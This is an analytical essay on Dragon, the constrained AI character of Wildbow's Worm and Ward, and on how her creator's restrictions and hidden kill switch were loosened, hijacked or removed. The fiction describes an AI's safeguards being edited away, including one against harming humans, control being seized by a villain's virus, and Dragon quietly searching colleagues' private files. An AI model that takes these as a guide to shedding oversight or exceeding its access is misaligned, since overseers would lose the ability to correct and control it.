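# Dragon, the constrained AI of Worm, in Wildbow's sequel Ward

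## Worm, Ward and the rules built into Dragon

*Ward* is a superhero web serial that John McCrae, writing as Wildbow, published between November 2017 and May 2020. It is the sequel to *Worm*, which ran from June 2011 to November 2013. Dragon, an artificial intelligence who works as a superhero, appears in both. Her creator wrote strict rules into her code, along with a hidden program that could destroy her. Much of her story in *Worm* concerns those rules and the people who loosened, exploited or replaced them.

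### The two serials

*Worm* runs to about 1.68 million words, which Tools & Toys' *Worm*, a review of the serial, equates to some 26 typical novels. *Ward* has 269 chapters, according to Worm Wiki's *Ward*, a fan encyclopedia article. In *About*, the page that introduces the sequel, McCrae warns readers not to start it without reading *Worm* first. He also explains there that the chapters are grouped into arcs, each roughly the length of a book, and that the interludes between arcs switch from the protagonist's viewpoint to someone else's. Side characters such as Dragon benefit from this form, and most of what readers know about her rules comes from a single chapter, *Worm*'s Interlude 10.5. In the main chapters she usually appears as a voice, a computer-generated face or a large armoured machine.

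The story takes place on Earth Bet, an alternate Earth that matches ours until 1982, when a golden man named Scion appears over the ocean. After that, some people who live through extreme trauma gain superpowers. These people are known as parahumans, or capes in everyday speech. A tinker is a parahuman whose power is to build technology far ahead of ordinary science. The Parahuman Response Team (PRT), a government agency, deals with parahuman crime, and the Protectorate is its allied organisation of heroes. The world is also under attack from the Endbringers, giant artificial creatures that wreck one city after another.

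*Worm* ends with Gold Morning, when Scion turns on humanity and kills billions of people across many parallel Earths before the parahumans defeat him. *Ward* opens two years later, as the survivors rebuild. According to McCrae's synopsis, the records, witnesses and facilities needed to hold villains accountable no longer exist, so everyone gets a second chance, and some notorious killers now pass as heroes.

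### Richter and his program

Andrew Richter was a tinker who specialised in artificial intelligence. According to Worm Wiki's *Andrew Richter*, he worked from an apartment in Deer Lake, Newfoundland, and released his programs from there. They gathered information, helped with research and sabotaged criminals' computers. They also emptied criminal organisations' bank accounts and gave the money to charity through proxies that made each donation look legitimate. Dragon began as the program that watched over his house. Richter developed her into an administrator for his other work and a test run for emulating a human mind. She can love and is by most accounts kind, but she does not think of herself as human and has said that "a sea cucumber's closer to being human than I am".

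According to Worm Wiki's *Dragon*, Richter worried about how much power an AI like Dragon could gain, so he built in rules, limits and fail-safes to keep her from growing too powerful or turning evil. She had done nothing to prompt them. Dragon compares him to a father who deliberately sterilises and cripples his newborn child.

Outside the story, Wildbow gave two explanations for the rules that complicate this picture of a frightened inventor. In a comment under one of *Worm*'s later chapters, Wildbow wrote that the rules were harsh because they were the work of "someone who expects to be alive in the coming years". Richter expected to watch Dragon, lift some restrictions and replace others with softer ones. On the forum Spacebattles, Wildbow pointed instead to the entities, the alien beings that are the source of all powers in the setting. Wildbow thought it would be "a grave oversight"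 for them to let a man create AIs without compelling him to keep those AIs bound. Worm Wiki infers from this that Richter's power probably had limits of its own, which shaped the limits he put on his creations.

Richter never got round to relaxing the rules he had built into Dragon. He died on 9 May 2005, when the Endbringer Leviathan sank Newfoundland. Dragon moved her data, the house program and about half a dozen smaller programs to a backup server in Vancouver, and then became a superhero. At first she managed information and hacked for the PRT in exchange for funding. Later she designed her first dragon-shaped suits, sold new technology to the PRT and joined the Guild, another team of heroes. To explain why nobody met her, she posed as an agoraphobic young woman who had withdrawn from the world after losing her home to Leviathan. A year to the day after the attack, under pressure from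 thieves who kept stealing her suits, she went through a trigger event, the kind of crisis that gives people powers, and became far more capable. In time people regarded her as the best tinker in the world, but she was still bound by the rules as Richter had left them.

### What each rule forbids

Dragon may not reproduce. According to Worm Wiki's list of her restrictions, compiled chiefly from Interlude 10.5, she cannot design or build another AI, upgrade an existing one, or split herself into several that run at the same time. The ban also covers assembly lines and any other automated way of making devices. Richter left her one exception, which lets her modify his own existing AIs to a degree. These restrictions mean that she has to do much of her work in person. Her power lets her understand other tinkers' designs and improve on them, which ought to give her the strength of an army, but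 to fight in a suit she downloads herself into a biological computer inside it. If an enemy destroys the suit, she restores herself from a backup.

Richter's code also forbids two Dragons from being active at once. If she discovered another running version of herself, the code would shut her down immediately, and each time she boots up, she must confirm that she is the only one before she can do anything else. Loading from a backup takes about thirty minutes, which is a long absence during a battle, and she loses all memories from after the backup's date.

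Richter also capped the speed of her thought far below what she could otherwise reach. She still thinks faster than any ordinary person. While Armsmaster, a tinker hero and colleague, was sending her one file, she read all the notes he had made since they last spoke.

Obedience is the rule with the gravest consequences for other people. Dragon must obey the authorities even when she thinks they are wrong. She reasons that if a despot seized the American government, she would have to obey that person and enforce the new regime's rules, however ruthless. Richter made no exception for how rulers gain power or what they order. A despot could do great harm this way because Dragon controls so much. She built many of the Protectorate's computer systems. She also runs one of Richter's old programs, which can search records and security footage to identify masked parahumans and, where there are enough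 cameras, find a particular person in seconds. Dragon uses it partly to protect heroes' secret identities, but a dictator could order her to use it to expose them.

The rule can do harm under an ordinary government too. Dragon is the warden of the Baumann Parahuman Containment Center, better known as the Birdcage, and in Interlude 6 a transport brings her three new prisoners. Lung and Bakuda are dangerous villains, and the third prisoner is a singer, Canary. Dragon has followed Canary's trial and does not believe that she deserves to be there, but Dragon has to obey the law. She does what she can within it by sending Canary to cell block E and explaining that she will be safest there if she accepts, or pretends to accept, the views of Lustrum, the inmate who leads the block. Dragon apologises before her mechanical arms carry Canary to the lift.

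A conscientious human warden might have behaved the same way. McCrae placed this scene four arcs before Interlude 10.5, the chapter that sets out the rules, so a first-time reader sees a decent official with an unpleasant job. After the interlude, the reader can see that Dragon could choose only the cell block and her tone of voice, while a human warden could have resigned or deliberately lost the paperwork.

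She must also put human lives before her own. Dragon would make that sacrifice willingly, but she resents the rule because she thinks a sacrifice or good deed is not really good if the person doing it has no choice. The people she rescues survive whatever her reasons, and Richter, who feared a malicious AI, would care more about their lives than about her moral credit. But her lack of choice also creates a problem for his plan. According to Worm Wiki, he meant to relax the restrictions as he tested her and became sure of her intentions. While the code forces her to be selfless, a kind Dragon and a merely compliant one would behave identically, so he cannot learn from this behavior what she would do without the rule.

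Wildbow wrote on another forum that Dragon had authority to kill, but only targets above a certain priority or threat level. When she catches the young villain Skitter in *Worm*, she says she has never killed a criminal and will not start now.

Dragon cannot edit her own programming to remove a restriction, including this one. She may not ask anyone except Richter to modify her, and she has to fight anyone else who tries. In one passage she wants to grow past her "inherent limitations" and to be friends with Armsmaster (Colin Wallis), but she cannot tell him exactly how she hopes to grow past them. The arrangement made some sense while Richter lived, because he could correct any mistake. After his death, nobody was entitled to revise the rules, although they had been designed to be revised.

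The last safeguard is Iron Maiden, a program Richter wrote that corrupts Dragon's code beyond recognition, including her backups and networks. He also made her unable to notice it, so she ignores any evidence that it exists. He presumably did this because an AI that knew of a kill switch might disarm it. But it also means that Dragon cannot guard the program or warn anyone when a stranger gets hold of it.

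### Defiant's edits

After a fight with the serial killer Mannequin left Wallis close to death, Dragon saved him with prosthetics based on her designs for a humanoid body of her own. He took a new name, Defiant. She told him that she was an AI, and the two became a couple. According to Worm Wiki, she eventually trusted him enough to let him alter her code, knowing that it would damage her. The article doesn't explain how she could allow this when she was required to fight anyone who tried.

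His first successes were workarounds. He enabled her to make simple AIs that could pilot her craft, although the ban on reproduction remained and hampered her badly. Overwriting a rule outright was more expensive. Worm Wiki lists three exchanges:

| What Dragon gained | What she lost |
|---|---|
| Freedom from the authorities | Her ability to speak and much of her motor control |
| Her speech again | The guarantee that her backups would load |
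| The ability to harm humans at will | Some long-term memory and some of her capacity to multitask |

The second exchange repaired damage done by the first. Readers can only guess why editing Dragon's obedience took away her speech, but the pattern suggests that Richter's restrictions shared code with ordinary functions, so nobody could remove one cleanly. The second exchange also left her without reliable backups. Dying in a suit had previously meant losing half an hour and some recent memories, but now any death could be permanent, including one suffered to save a human life.

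Defiant's adjustments also harmed other people, as they were one reason why Dragon, as warden, failed to notice a message from Panacea, a healer inside the Birdcage. The third exchange also differs in kind from the first. Freeing Dragon from a hypothetical despot protects the public, at least if her judgement is good, whereas letting her harm people at will removes a protection the public had and leaves only her character in its place. *Worm* gives its readers plenty of grounds to trust her character, but Richter had none when he wrote the code, because she had not yet done anything.

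### Saint and the kill switch

Saint, whose team of thieves, the Dragonslayers, had been stealing Dragon's suits, had meanwhile obtained Iron Maiden. He renamed it Ascalon, after the weapon Saint George uses to kill the dragon in legend. He had beaten Dragon three times in her early years as a hero, though she reported only one of the losses. According to a passage in *Ward*, he cut her off from her satellites, destroyed whatever machine she was inhabiting, and blocked her final upload, so that she woke from an hours-old backup with no idea how he had done it. He then built armour for his team from the machine's parts.

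Late in *Worm*, before Gold Morning, Saint used Ascalon to kill Dragon. Defiant had been dismantling her restrictions for some time by then. Saint's motives have to be inferred from his history with Richter's programs, which supports two readings. Worm Wiki reproduces an excerpt from his interlude, 26.x, in which the Dragonslayers have already shut down one of those programs, a manhunter that "had been going rogue". That gave him a reason to fear Dragon, the most powerful of Richter's creations, particularly as Defiant removed her restrictions. The names he chose suggest that he saw himself as the hero.

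In the same excerpt, another of Richter's programs had funded the Dragonslayers by robbing organised crime until an outside agency stopped it. The group shut that program down only because it was useless by then. So Saint was selective about which of Richter's programs he objected to, and he fought in armour made from the property of the AI he killed. His fear may still have been sincere, but this makes him a poor guardian for a kill switch, and nothing in Richter's design limited its use to a good one. Readers still disagree about whether he was justified, and he returns in the sequel.

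### Teacher's code and Pandora

During Gold Morning another villain, Teacher, brought Dragon back. He turns people into skilled but obedient servants, and he had led a cell block in the Birdcage while Dragon was its warden. Worm Wiki says he added a virus that stopped her from opposing him. This was narrower than Richter's rule, which made her carry out every lawful order, but it was worse in that it bound her to Teacher himself rather than to public authorities, who at least in principle answer to someone.

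After the fighting, Dragon and Defiant settled in one of the new communities and helped to industrialise it. Defiant named her Tess Theresa Richter because she had been the third test. He also looked for a way to remove her remaining restrictions, above all the ones Teacher had imposed, which terrified her. In the epilogue chapter Teneral e.3, he tried to do this with Pandora, a modified version of Dragon made from a backup older than his own edits. One part of Worm Wiki's article describes Pandora attacking Dragon and overwriting some of her code, while another describes the two merging to get rid of Teacher's additions. These descriptions are compatible but leave it unclear how far Dragon agreed to what happened to her. The article's quotations from the scene include "I forgot how much I disliked the me of yesteryear" and "I only want to be free."

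Pandora should not have been possible under the original rules. Dragon should have shut down on discovering a second active copy of herself, and Pandora should have refused to act until she knew she was alone. Defiant had either already dealt with that prohibition or switched it off when he modified Pandora. Their meeting is fairly good evidence that at least one of Richter's rules no longer worked as he had intended.

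### Which rules are left when *Ward* opens

About the others, Worm Wiki says only that the merger altered "some, perhaps all" of Dragon's safeguards, which does not necessarily mean it removed them. Pandora dated from before Defiant had lifted any of Dragon's restrictions, so unless he changed the relevant parts of her, she carried Richter's original rules, and the merger could have restored restrictions as well as lifting them. It could equally have undone damage, since the earlier Dragon had her speech, her full memory and backups that were sure to load.

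Before Saint's attack, the duty to obey was the rule Defiant had most clearly broken, but its state after Teacher's repairs and the merger is uncertain. The ban on reproduction was still in force when Defiant built his workaround. The article records no edit that lifted the cap on Dragon's thinking speed, the ban on changing her own code, or her blindness to the kill switch, although Ascalon had by then been used in front of everyone who knew her. The merger was specifically meant to remove only one set of controls, Teacher's virus.

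Richter wrote Dragon's duty to obey the authorities for a world with an American government, courts and a PRT. Two years after Gold Morning, the old institutions are in ruins and former villains work as heroes. Even if that duty survived, it is no longer clear whom Dragon would have to treat as the authorities.

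## Dragon in Ward

Wildbow published *Ward* on the Parahumans website, where each chapter is labeled with the name and number of its arc. For most of the story, readers see Dragon from the outside, usually through the protagonist, Victoria Dallon, a young flying hero who works under the name Antares. Readers therefore tend to learn what Dragon can't do from what Dragon tells other characters, and she withholds some information from some of them.

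### Return to public work

Dragon begins the sequel in hiding. According to Worm Wiki, growing instability in the City, the settlement on Earth Gimel where many survivors live, forced her to start responding to emergencies again. She met with disdain but still helped to rally the remaining heroes. In chapter 8.2, from Parahumans' *Beacon* (2018), Defiant raps a metal gauntlet on the hangar door by one of her craft, turning more heads than necessary, and Victoria reflects that he isn't the kind of man who cares. Dragon has to care more about how people react, because her fleet of armed machines frightens them whatever she intends.

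At the end of chapter 10.13, in Parahumans' *Polarize*, Dragon explains why she can't do more to help. Gunmen have ambushed heroes who were investigating an attack on another team. Several members of Victoria's team, Breakthrough, are in hospital, including Lookout, an eleven-year-old tinker with two bullet wounds. Victoria leaves them to collect some files from Dragon, who tells her by phone that she wishes she could do more, but "I'm being watched too carefully to intervene in subtle ways". Dragon could help openly only by deploying her machines, and she doubts that this would calm the public.

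Dragon never says who is watching, and Victoria doesn't ask. Worm Wiki takes the remark to mean that third parties are restraining her, which is more than the dialogue supports. A watcher could deter Dragon without controlling her, and could be a government, a villain or a suspicious public. Nothing she says hints at a restriction in her code, but one is possible, since she had not yet told the heroes that she was an AI and would have had reason to describe it as something else.

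Dragon could send the machines, but she holds them back because she thinks sending them would make matters worse. Two arcs later, two of her craft go to Brockton Bay, well away from the City, to try to stop the villain March.

The same phone call suggests that the watchers have not stopped Dragon from gathering information. When Dragon asks how the team is, Victoria admits she is somewhat surprised that Dragon didn't check the hospital's computers first. Without quite denying it, Dragon answers that admitting that sort of thing "gets you in trouble", and that she wanted to hear it from Victoria. A few minutes later she plays Victoria audio from a private meeting of villains.

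The files are the surviving archives of the PRT. Jeanne Wynn, a powerful figure in the City's government, had asked Dragon to hand them over as part of a bargain with Victoria. Under Richter's rules, a lawful request might have left Dragon no choice, but she talks as if she has one. She and Defiant think that being in Wynn's favour "isn't necessarily a good thing", but they are willing to trust Victoria because her reasons are good. Dragon has redacted the identities of heroes and of very few villains, and if Victoria wants to see something redacted, they will discuss it. The file on Tattletale, a villain with whom Victoria has a long history, is open, but Dragon warns that she would wonder why Victoria was reading it. In *Worm*, Dragon carried out orders whatever she thought of them, so her opinions prove little here. Her willingness to negotiate over access is better evidence that she no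 longer has to obey.

The last file contains a missing therapist's notes on Victoria's teammates. The therapist had wanted a shortened version to go to appropriate people if she disappeared. Dragon has already tried other candidates, including Victoria's own therapist, who said he couldn't take the cases on. Victoria glimpses a possible diagnosis and a mention of suicidal thoughts and says she shouldn't be looking, and the screen goes black. Dragon tells her she should look, and the screen comes back on. Dragon has cut the notes down to what she thinks Victoria needs to know, but putting the team's safety ahead of its members' privacy is still her own decision.

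### What the heroes learn about her

Dragon's cover story, that she was a recluse, lasted until chapter 13.11, *Black*. Worm Wiki reports that a bid for power by Teacher forced her to reveal her identity as an AI to the Wardens, the leading hero organisation, and to the teams that worked with them.

Victoria accepts Dragon because of her record. In a passage that Worm Wiki quotes, she reasons that Dragon is a heroine "by deed, by action, and by the impact she'd had on the world". Victoria distrusts powers and worries about anything big that comes from them, but she can look past that in Dragon's case. So her remaining doubt is about Dragon's origin in Richter's power. She doesn't seem to mind that Dragon is a machine, and she doesn't ask for a guarantee in the code. Her reasoning has the same weakness as Richter's plan to test Dragon, because Dragon did many of her good deeds when the rules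 left her no choice.

An enemy also used Dragon despite her good intentions. In a later chapter she apologises to Victoria for playing "an unwitting part in the disinformation campaign", which damaged Victoria's relationships with other people. She doesn't describe the part. Lookout later names "Teacher's propaganda" as one of the reasons Victoria lost other people's trust, so the campaign was probably his. He may have fed Dragon falsehoods that she passed on in good faith. Since he had once planted code in her, readers might also suspect that he had tampered with her again, though the apology doesn't mention it.

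To make amends, Dragon gives Victoria a laser gun from one of her machines. Victoria doesn't blame her, and says the gun let her pull back from fights and survey the situation, which helped her help people. The gun didn't last long, and every tinker who saw what became of it was dismayed.

### Cut off from her satellites

Dragon joined the first wave of the heroes' raid on Teacher's base and disappeared. The base lay on the other side of a portal, and interference cut her and Defiant off as the battle began. Worm Wiki quotes an explanation from *From Within* 16.1, evidently by Defiant. He says Dragon is immensely powerful but, like any tinker, depends on work she has prepared in advance. Beyond the portal, her only satellites for remote access were those she had deployed after arriving, so she and Defiant decided not to rush into a tinker's stronghold.

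Saint had beaten Dragon in the same way years earlier, and he was now working for Teacher. In chapter 15.z, from Parahumans' *Dying*, Teacher reads a note Saint left on the base's system about an enemy hacker possibly using Saint's own equipment as a relay. Saint knew this weakness better than anyone, though Teacher may not have needed his advice.

Nothing in this account suggests that Dragon's code was at fault. She could hardly have joined the raid on Teacher's headquarters if his virus, one of the old controls on her, had still worked, so the merger with Pandora had probably achieved its main purpose.

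After the battle, Dragon began preparing for the evacuation of the City. She built infrastructure for new tent cities, including one or more places where people might settle permanently.

### The tireless body in the lobby

Later in the story, parahumans begin to turn into Titans, colossal beings with enlarged versions of their powers. Dragon's machines destroy the minions of one Titan, Ophion, and then drive him off. Six of the machines go on to another battle, where the Titan Skadi ambushes them and destroys four. Dragon has to fight defensively after that.

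Early in chapter 19.z, from Parahumans' *Infrared*, Dragon waits in the lobby of the Wardens' headquarters for the final offensive to gather. The heroes around her have unwashed hair and grimy costumes, and they lean on walls and crates or sit on the stairs. Her mechanical body, which has a vat-grown biological computer at its core, stands up straight. She doesn't know whether to pretend to be tired, because people might find the pretence deceptive but might think her aloof without it. She finds that it was easier to know how to stand when she was "maintaining a lie".

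Meanwhile she is fighting a battle elsewhere with four ships she built earlier that day. One sprays a liquid that hardens into three-quarters of a mile of crystal around a Titan's head and shoulder. Another fires seeds of nanotechnology from a railgun, and a third carries ten kinds of disruption equipment, which she uses to distort a portal while a Titan is halfway through it. The Titan leaves a quarter of her body behind. As the fighting gets worse, Dragon notices that her body in the lobby has gone still enough to be mistaken for a statue. She shifts position, then smiles and nods at a young Warden. When the meeting starts she takes a seat on the stage, although she doesn't need to sit.

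Dragon adjusts her behaviour because she fears that her colleagues will see her as a robot, although no rule requires her to. The frozen body also suggests that her attention is finite, but it could be a lapse in a habit she has to keep up consciously.

Dragon delegates tasks to programs that run under her, which the chapter calls child processes and a child system. The processes work out every place where a Titan might next appear so that she can order people out of the way. She then messages Anomaly, a hero who retired after Gold Morning, because she needs reinforcements. She makes his phone ring although he has set it to mute. When he calls back, she has too much else to attend to, so she leaves the conversation to the child system, which the chapter describes as "capable".

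Richter's bans on copies, new AIs and automated manufacturing would once have made much of this difficult or impossible. Dragon now controls a body and four ships at once, but this needn't break the ban on copies, because a single instance could operate all five. The building of the ships is harder to reconcile with the ban on automated manufacturing. Nobody describes how she made them, but building four in part of a day implies a good deal of automation.

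Defiant's workaround in *Worm* gave Dragon simple AIs that could pilot craft. In *Ward*, one of her child systems can talk to a reluctant, retired hero about returning to a war, which is a more demanding task. In a later chapter, Defiant thinks of "several of Dragon's A.I." as taking the place of his usual ship, the Uther. Dragon may have designed all these programs herself, which would mean that the ban on creating AIs had gone. But she could also have adapted Richter's own programs, which he always allowed her to do, or built on Defiant's workaround. The story shows that the ban no longer stops her from getting the help she needs, but it doesn't show that anyone has deleted it.

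### A colleague's file

In the lobby, a large, shaggy cape called Cryptid bumps into Thunderdome, a new Warden who is sitting in a corner with her head down. Dragon wants to know what is wrong, so she looks through the files and logs. Thunderdome's former team, Javelin, has just died. In an interview when she joined the Wardens, Thunderdome had said that a teammate told her she was only a figurehead, chosen for her looks and social media following, and then spat in her face. Dragon also reads follow-up interviews with other members of Javelin. She concludes that the loss must feel complicated.

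Dragon kneels down, tells Thunderdome that her present team loves her, and says she is sorry about Javelin. The chapter confirms that the team loves her. Dragon then offers a hand to help her up, and sensors in the arm detect blood, alerting Dragon to an injury Thunderdome hasn't mentioned.

Dragon's kindness is real, and it works because she knows things that Thunderdome didn't choose to tell her. An ordinary friend might simply have asked, but Dragon read the file before asking whether Thunderdome was all right, and she doesn't reveal what she read. She had joked to Victoria on the phone about the trouble that such admissions cause. By now she is drawing on a hundred thousand files and the logs of every message sent by phone or internet. The emergency justifies much of that access, but it less clearly justifies looking up a colleague's old quarrel. Only Dragon's own tact limits this kind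 of search. Her tact is enough in Thunderdome's case, though Thunderdome can't know that she relied on it.

Thunderdome lets the collision with Cryptid go, saying it isn't the time for grudges. Dragon agrees and calls up camera footage of Saint sitting on a cot in his cell. The chapter calls it "food for thought".

### Saint's research

She acts on the thought in chapter 20.a, from Parahumans' *Last*. The heroes need a way to disrupt the Machine Army, a spreading network of machines that absorbs the technology it captures. Saint has spent years arming himself against artificial intelligence, so Dragon connects him to his home computer, where he looks up electromagnetic pulses and other ways to block signals. Defiant, whose viewpoint the chapter follows, still thinks Saint is petty and stupid, and remembers that he used several of the same methods to hunt Dragon.

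Dragon takes a considerable risk by giving Saint back the research of a man who specialised in defeating machines like her, since Saint once killed her. She talks with him while he works, so he isn't entirely unsupervised, but when Defiant later asks where they stand with the Machine Army, she answers that it is up to Saint now. Richter's rule that she must put human lives before her own would also have favoured this decision, so the decision can't prove that the rule is gone. But the moment with the camera suggests that she had weighed her grudge against the need for his help before she went to him.

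### Preparing to die

By this point the heroes have one plan left, and it requires most of them to die. Fortuna, the most powerful Titan, is completing the work of the entities, the aliens behind all powers, which will end in humanity's destruction. In chapter 20.10, also from Parahumans' *Last*, Victoria explains that the heroes mean to act after Fortuna completes her plan but before the explosion that follows. The tinker Riley Davis, formerly the killer Bonesaw, has supplied a formula that spreads by touch. Parahumans who receive it fall asleep, dream and then die, and their dreams are supposed to pollute the aliens' network with human experience. The plan is not guaranteed to work. Capes may refuse the formula, but the Wardens force it on the most dangerous prisoners.

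Under the plan, the Titan Dauntless, once a hero on Defiant's team, may also lose what remains of his human self. Before making her own decision, Dragon asks Defiant whether Dauntless would agree "to give up his very being to contribute". Her concern is similar to her objection in *Worm* to being forced to sacrifice herself.

Defiant tells Dragon he doesn't want either of them to die. He feels greedy for more time with her. She doesn't argue, but reminds him of the children they got to know in Dracheheim, and of a boy brave enough to wave at him, and says they are doing this for the children. She has doubts too. Earlier in the battle, she asks him what he thinks, and he calls it "a rare moment of insecurity, Mrs. Wallis".

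Back at headquarters, Victoria passes the effect to Defiant through a patch of skin on his forearm. Dragon bends down and kisses the spot, which the chapter calls "purely ceremonial" because a touch can't infect her. Then she begins to shut down her systems, and her facilities on two Earths prepare to wipe everything.

A human cape who accepts the plan accepts one death. Dragon must also destroy her backups, or she could return. Richter designed his kill switch to do this to her without her knowledge, on someone else's decision. She begins doing it herself, in front of her colleagues, when she could easily have claimed that the plan didn't apply to her. If the old rule about human lives is still in force, she may have had no real choice, but nobody in the scene gives her an order, and she offers a personal reason.

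How her death would help is uncertain. Worm Wiki presumes that the wipe would reproduce what the formula does to human parahumans. A reader commenting under the chapter pointed out that Dragon has had a trigger event and so has a connection to the source of powers, but that the method depends on dreaming. The reader wondered whether death alone would be enough, or whether Dragon had written a program to simulate a dream.

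Dragon is active again in the epilogue, though Worm Wiki's summary leaves open whether the wipe ever ran, or what she lost if it did. After Riley warns her that Lookout is up to something, Dragon investigates and finds that Lookout has secretly preserved a remnant of Tristan Vera, a dead member of Breakthrough, in the hope of bringing him back. Dragon takes what she has found to Victoria, as she had done with the therapist's notes.

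## The Machine Army and the Simurgh

Two other artificial beings, the Machine Army and the Simurgh, fight in the last battles of *Ward*, and neither shows any sign of rules like Richter's. The Machine Army is the technology-absorbing network that Saint was working to disrupt. The Simurgh is an Endbringer, a winged white giant who foresees events and arranges them. Late in the story, she uses the Army to take Dragon out of a battle.

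### How the Machine Army grows

In chapter 16.2, from Parahumans' *From Within* (2019), the heroes hear that the Machine Army has reached Boston on Earth Bet. A team has slowed it down, swept the area one last time and found a crude interdimensional effect left over from somebody's power. This is one of several crises the heroes can't find enough people to handle.

By chapter 19.z, on Parahumans, the Army also has an installation on Gimel, the Earth where the survivors built their City. Its network covers 15.9 million square kilometres, a little less than the area of Russia. Capes have formed a perimeter around the installation. One of them is Legend, a hero who fires lasers and is supposed to be recuperating from fights with the Titans. The robots are about the size of refrigerators and walk on spidery legs. When some start carrying forcefields that reflect his lasers, he bends his shots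 at right angles to hit them from below. Other machines then lift the crippled ones, presumably to keep using their forcefields. He shoots those machines too, but this takes concentration, which Dragon expects to falter.

In chapter 20.a, also on Parahumans, Defiant reflects that anything the Army scrounges passes through its entire network. It may take minutes or months to make sense of one broken device, but then every drone, tool and installation gets the improvement. Tinkers leave a lot of devices behind, so once the perimeter has collapsed, Dragon runs a program that searches months-old data for every place a tinker has been, in case there is an abandoned workshop for the Army to find.

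The Army takes whatever technology it finds. Dragon also depends on other people's inventions, and according to Worm Wiki, her power is useless without other tinkers to copy from. The protagonist of *Worm* supposes that Dragon joined the hero teams partly to see her colleagues' work and whatever they confiscated from criminals.

Neither 19.z nor 20.a explains who built the Army, whether anyone meant it to spread, or whether it has a mind. Wildbow tells parts of 19.z from the viewpoints of Dragon, Riley Davis and the Simurgh, but never from the Army's. The best evidence of a mind comes in 20.a, after Defiant fires a weapon that flattens a mile of city. Half the robots nearby turn aside to examine the damage, pausing as if to stare at it, and he thinks that the Army "had decided it wanted what he had", though he is guessing in the middle of a battle. The robots can evidently notice something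 new, treat it as valuable and change course, but a program that experiences nothing could do the same.

### Why Dragon keeps away

When Legend starts to struggle, Defiant suggests sending the Bakunawa Zero, the ship that carries Dragon's disruption equipment. She had planned to use it to jam the links between the robots, so that she could cut the network into sections and destroy them separately. But she calls it a last resort, because the Army would incorporate any of her technology it captured and would start decrypting her security if it reached her network. Defiant tells her she can't be "brute forced". She answers that she wouldn't underestimate the machines and that the other Wardens agreed she should stay clear of them. The same goes for Defiant, and he doesn't argue.

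The agreement puts the heroes at a disadvantage, because Dragon, their best tinker, can only ask other people to go. One of them, Drank Tank, is injured and tired but has the right equipment. Still, her capture would be worse than her absence. The perimeter may fail sooner without her, but if the Army captures her, all its robots could use everything she knows. The agreement also differs greatly from the restrictions Richter wrote, because Dragon accepts the reasons for it, can explain them to someone who doubts them, and is free to abandon it in an emergency.

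### What the Simurgh is for

The Simurgh was the third Endbringer to appear. According to TV Tropes' *The Endbringers*, a reader-written guide, she does less immediate damage than the others but adjusts events so that survivors of her attacks cause disasters months or years later. The authorities walled off the cities she had attacked and tattooed the people inside, and she made the quarantines part of her plans.

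The Simurgh's section of 19.z explains her purpose. The entities give a species powers, set its members against each other for about three hundred years and study the results. The Endbringers come from "a pool of emergency resources" for cycles that go wrong. Behemoth is meant to break stasis. Leviathan destroys land and resources, which drives communities into conflict as they move. The Simurgh comes from structures meant for a species that has wiped itself out. She can create a forced simulation, which yields poorer information than a natural conflict but is useful if that conflict ends too soon.

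Wildbow describes the Simurgh's creator only as "an administrator of the highest order". The usual candidate is Eidolon, whom people in *Worm* generally considered the most powerful parahuman. Scion told him that he had needed worthy opponents, which suggests that Eidolon's power made the Endbringers without his knowledge. But TV Tropes points to an interlude in *Worm* that shows similar creatures in a timeline where he didn't make them. The "pool" in 19.z better fits the idea that he called up something the entities had already designed.

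This cycle has failed because the entities died, and the Simurgh means to keep it going until another entity arrives, which she expects to take three or four billion years. Her simulation would consist of real people living on a real planet in roles she had assigned. She foresees a pregnant woman thirty years in the future, smiling as the Simurgh's signal fills her unborn child with rage. The child will belong to a caste bred to find the most inventive ways of hurting people. Other castes will be researchers, theorists and managers, who will work harder because the bottom seven percent of each caste goes to the torturers. In chapter 20.10, on Parahumans, Victoria cites an estimate that 99.9 percent of humanity would have ended up in such roles.

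The Simurgh's plan includes rebellion. She has a second drive, to make war on her creator, so she creates a nemesis for herself who frees people and disrupts the system. His disruption keeps the simulation from becoming too sterile, so a rebel could do everything right and still give her what she needs.

### The crow and the helping hand

To bring this future about, the Simurgh works backwards from it to the events that would cause it. One of them is a change of heart in Cryptid, whose real name is Chris Elman. He is a former member of Victoria's team and a clone of Lab Rat, an inmate who led a cell block in Dragon's Birdcage. The Simurgh only needs him to have certain experiences within about half an hour and draw his own conclusion, so she doesn't need to plant an order in his head.

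She begins by taking flight. Titan Fortuna reacts by sending other Titans into battle, and their movements shake a damaged building. An icicle falls from its gutter and startles a crow. The crow lands near Cryptid as he takes cover, and he notices it.

The Simurgh also wrecks part of the city to change the route of another Titan, Auger, who then encounters and kills Thunderdome's old team, Javelin. Thunderdome is grieving for them in the lobby when Cryptid bumps into her, and he watches Dragon help her up. He thinks that in other circumstances he might be attracted to someone like Thunderdome, briefly wonders about his place in the world, and hides the thought behind resentment.

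At the Army's perimeter, the Simurgh crushes a heroine underfoot. The heroine would have gone with Lady Photon, one of the capes Valkyrie had brought back from the dead, to ask for Riley's help. Riley knew the heroine and would have felt less isolated with her there. A frightened member of the Wardens' staff goes instead, and during the call that follows, Riley says she doesn't really mind being alone. Cryptid, taking a break from the fighting, overhears her and recognises himself in the remark.

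Cryptid can turn into bird-like forms that detach his mind from his body, or shield the vulnerable parts of it. A few minutes later, he reflects that he neither offers help nor needs it. If the world went mad under the Simurgh, he could stay a bird and remain apart from the madness. At that point he starts to sympathise with her.

Dragon's kindness to Thunderdome was sincere, but the Simurgh used it. The Simurgh had caused the grief that prompted it and knew how Cryptid would interpret the sight. Wildbow puts the crow first in the chapter and Dragon's gesture soon after, so readers take both at face value until the Simurgh's section.

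In chapter 20.8, on Parahumans, Cryptid warns that every cape holding back the Machine Army and the Titans will leave to attack the Simurgh. He is largely right, as the perimeter is gone by 20.a. His arguments can still be sound despite the Simurgh's influence on him, which makes it harder for the others to know when to distrust him. He also boasts that he understood "Dragon and what she was". By 20.10 the Simurgh has lost, and the Wardens are planning to imprison Cryptid for spreading half-truths.

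The Simurgh had been sure that no future she could interpret would go against her. But she couldn't see the rest of the meeting in the lobby, because Dinah Alcott, a young heroine who also sees the future, had used her power there. The Simurgh could have flown closer to learn more, but she decided that it didn't matter.

### One altered transmission

In a few lines of the same passage, the Simurgh changes a transmission between two machines and foresees that Dragon will pull back while Defiant charges in. She regards both as "handled". Wildbow doesn't identify the machines or say how she changed the transmission.

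According to Worm Wiki's account of chapters 20.1 to 20.3, the Simurgh compromised Dragon and Defiant's communication protocols during the first fight against her. As a result, the Bakunawa Zero was hit in the face with Machine Army matter. Dragon had held the ship back as a last resort against the Army, precisely to keep it from reaching her, but the ship gave the Army a way to do so.

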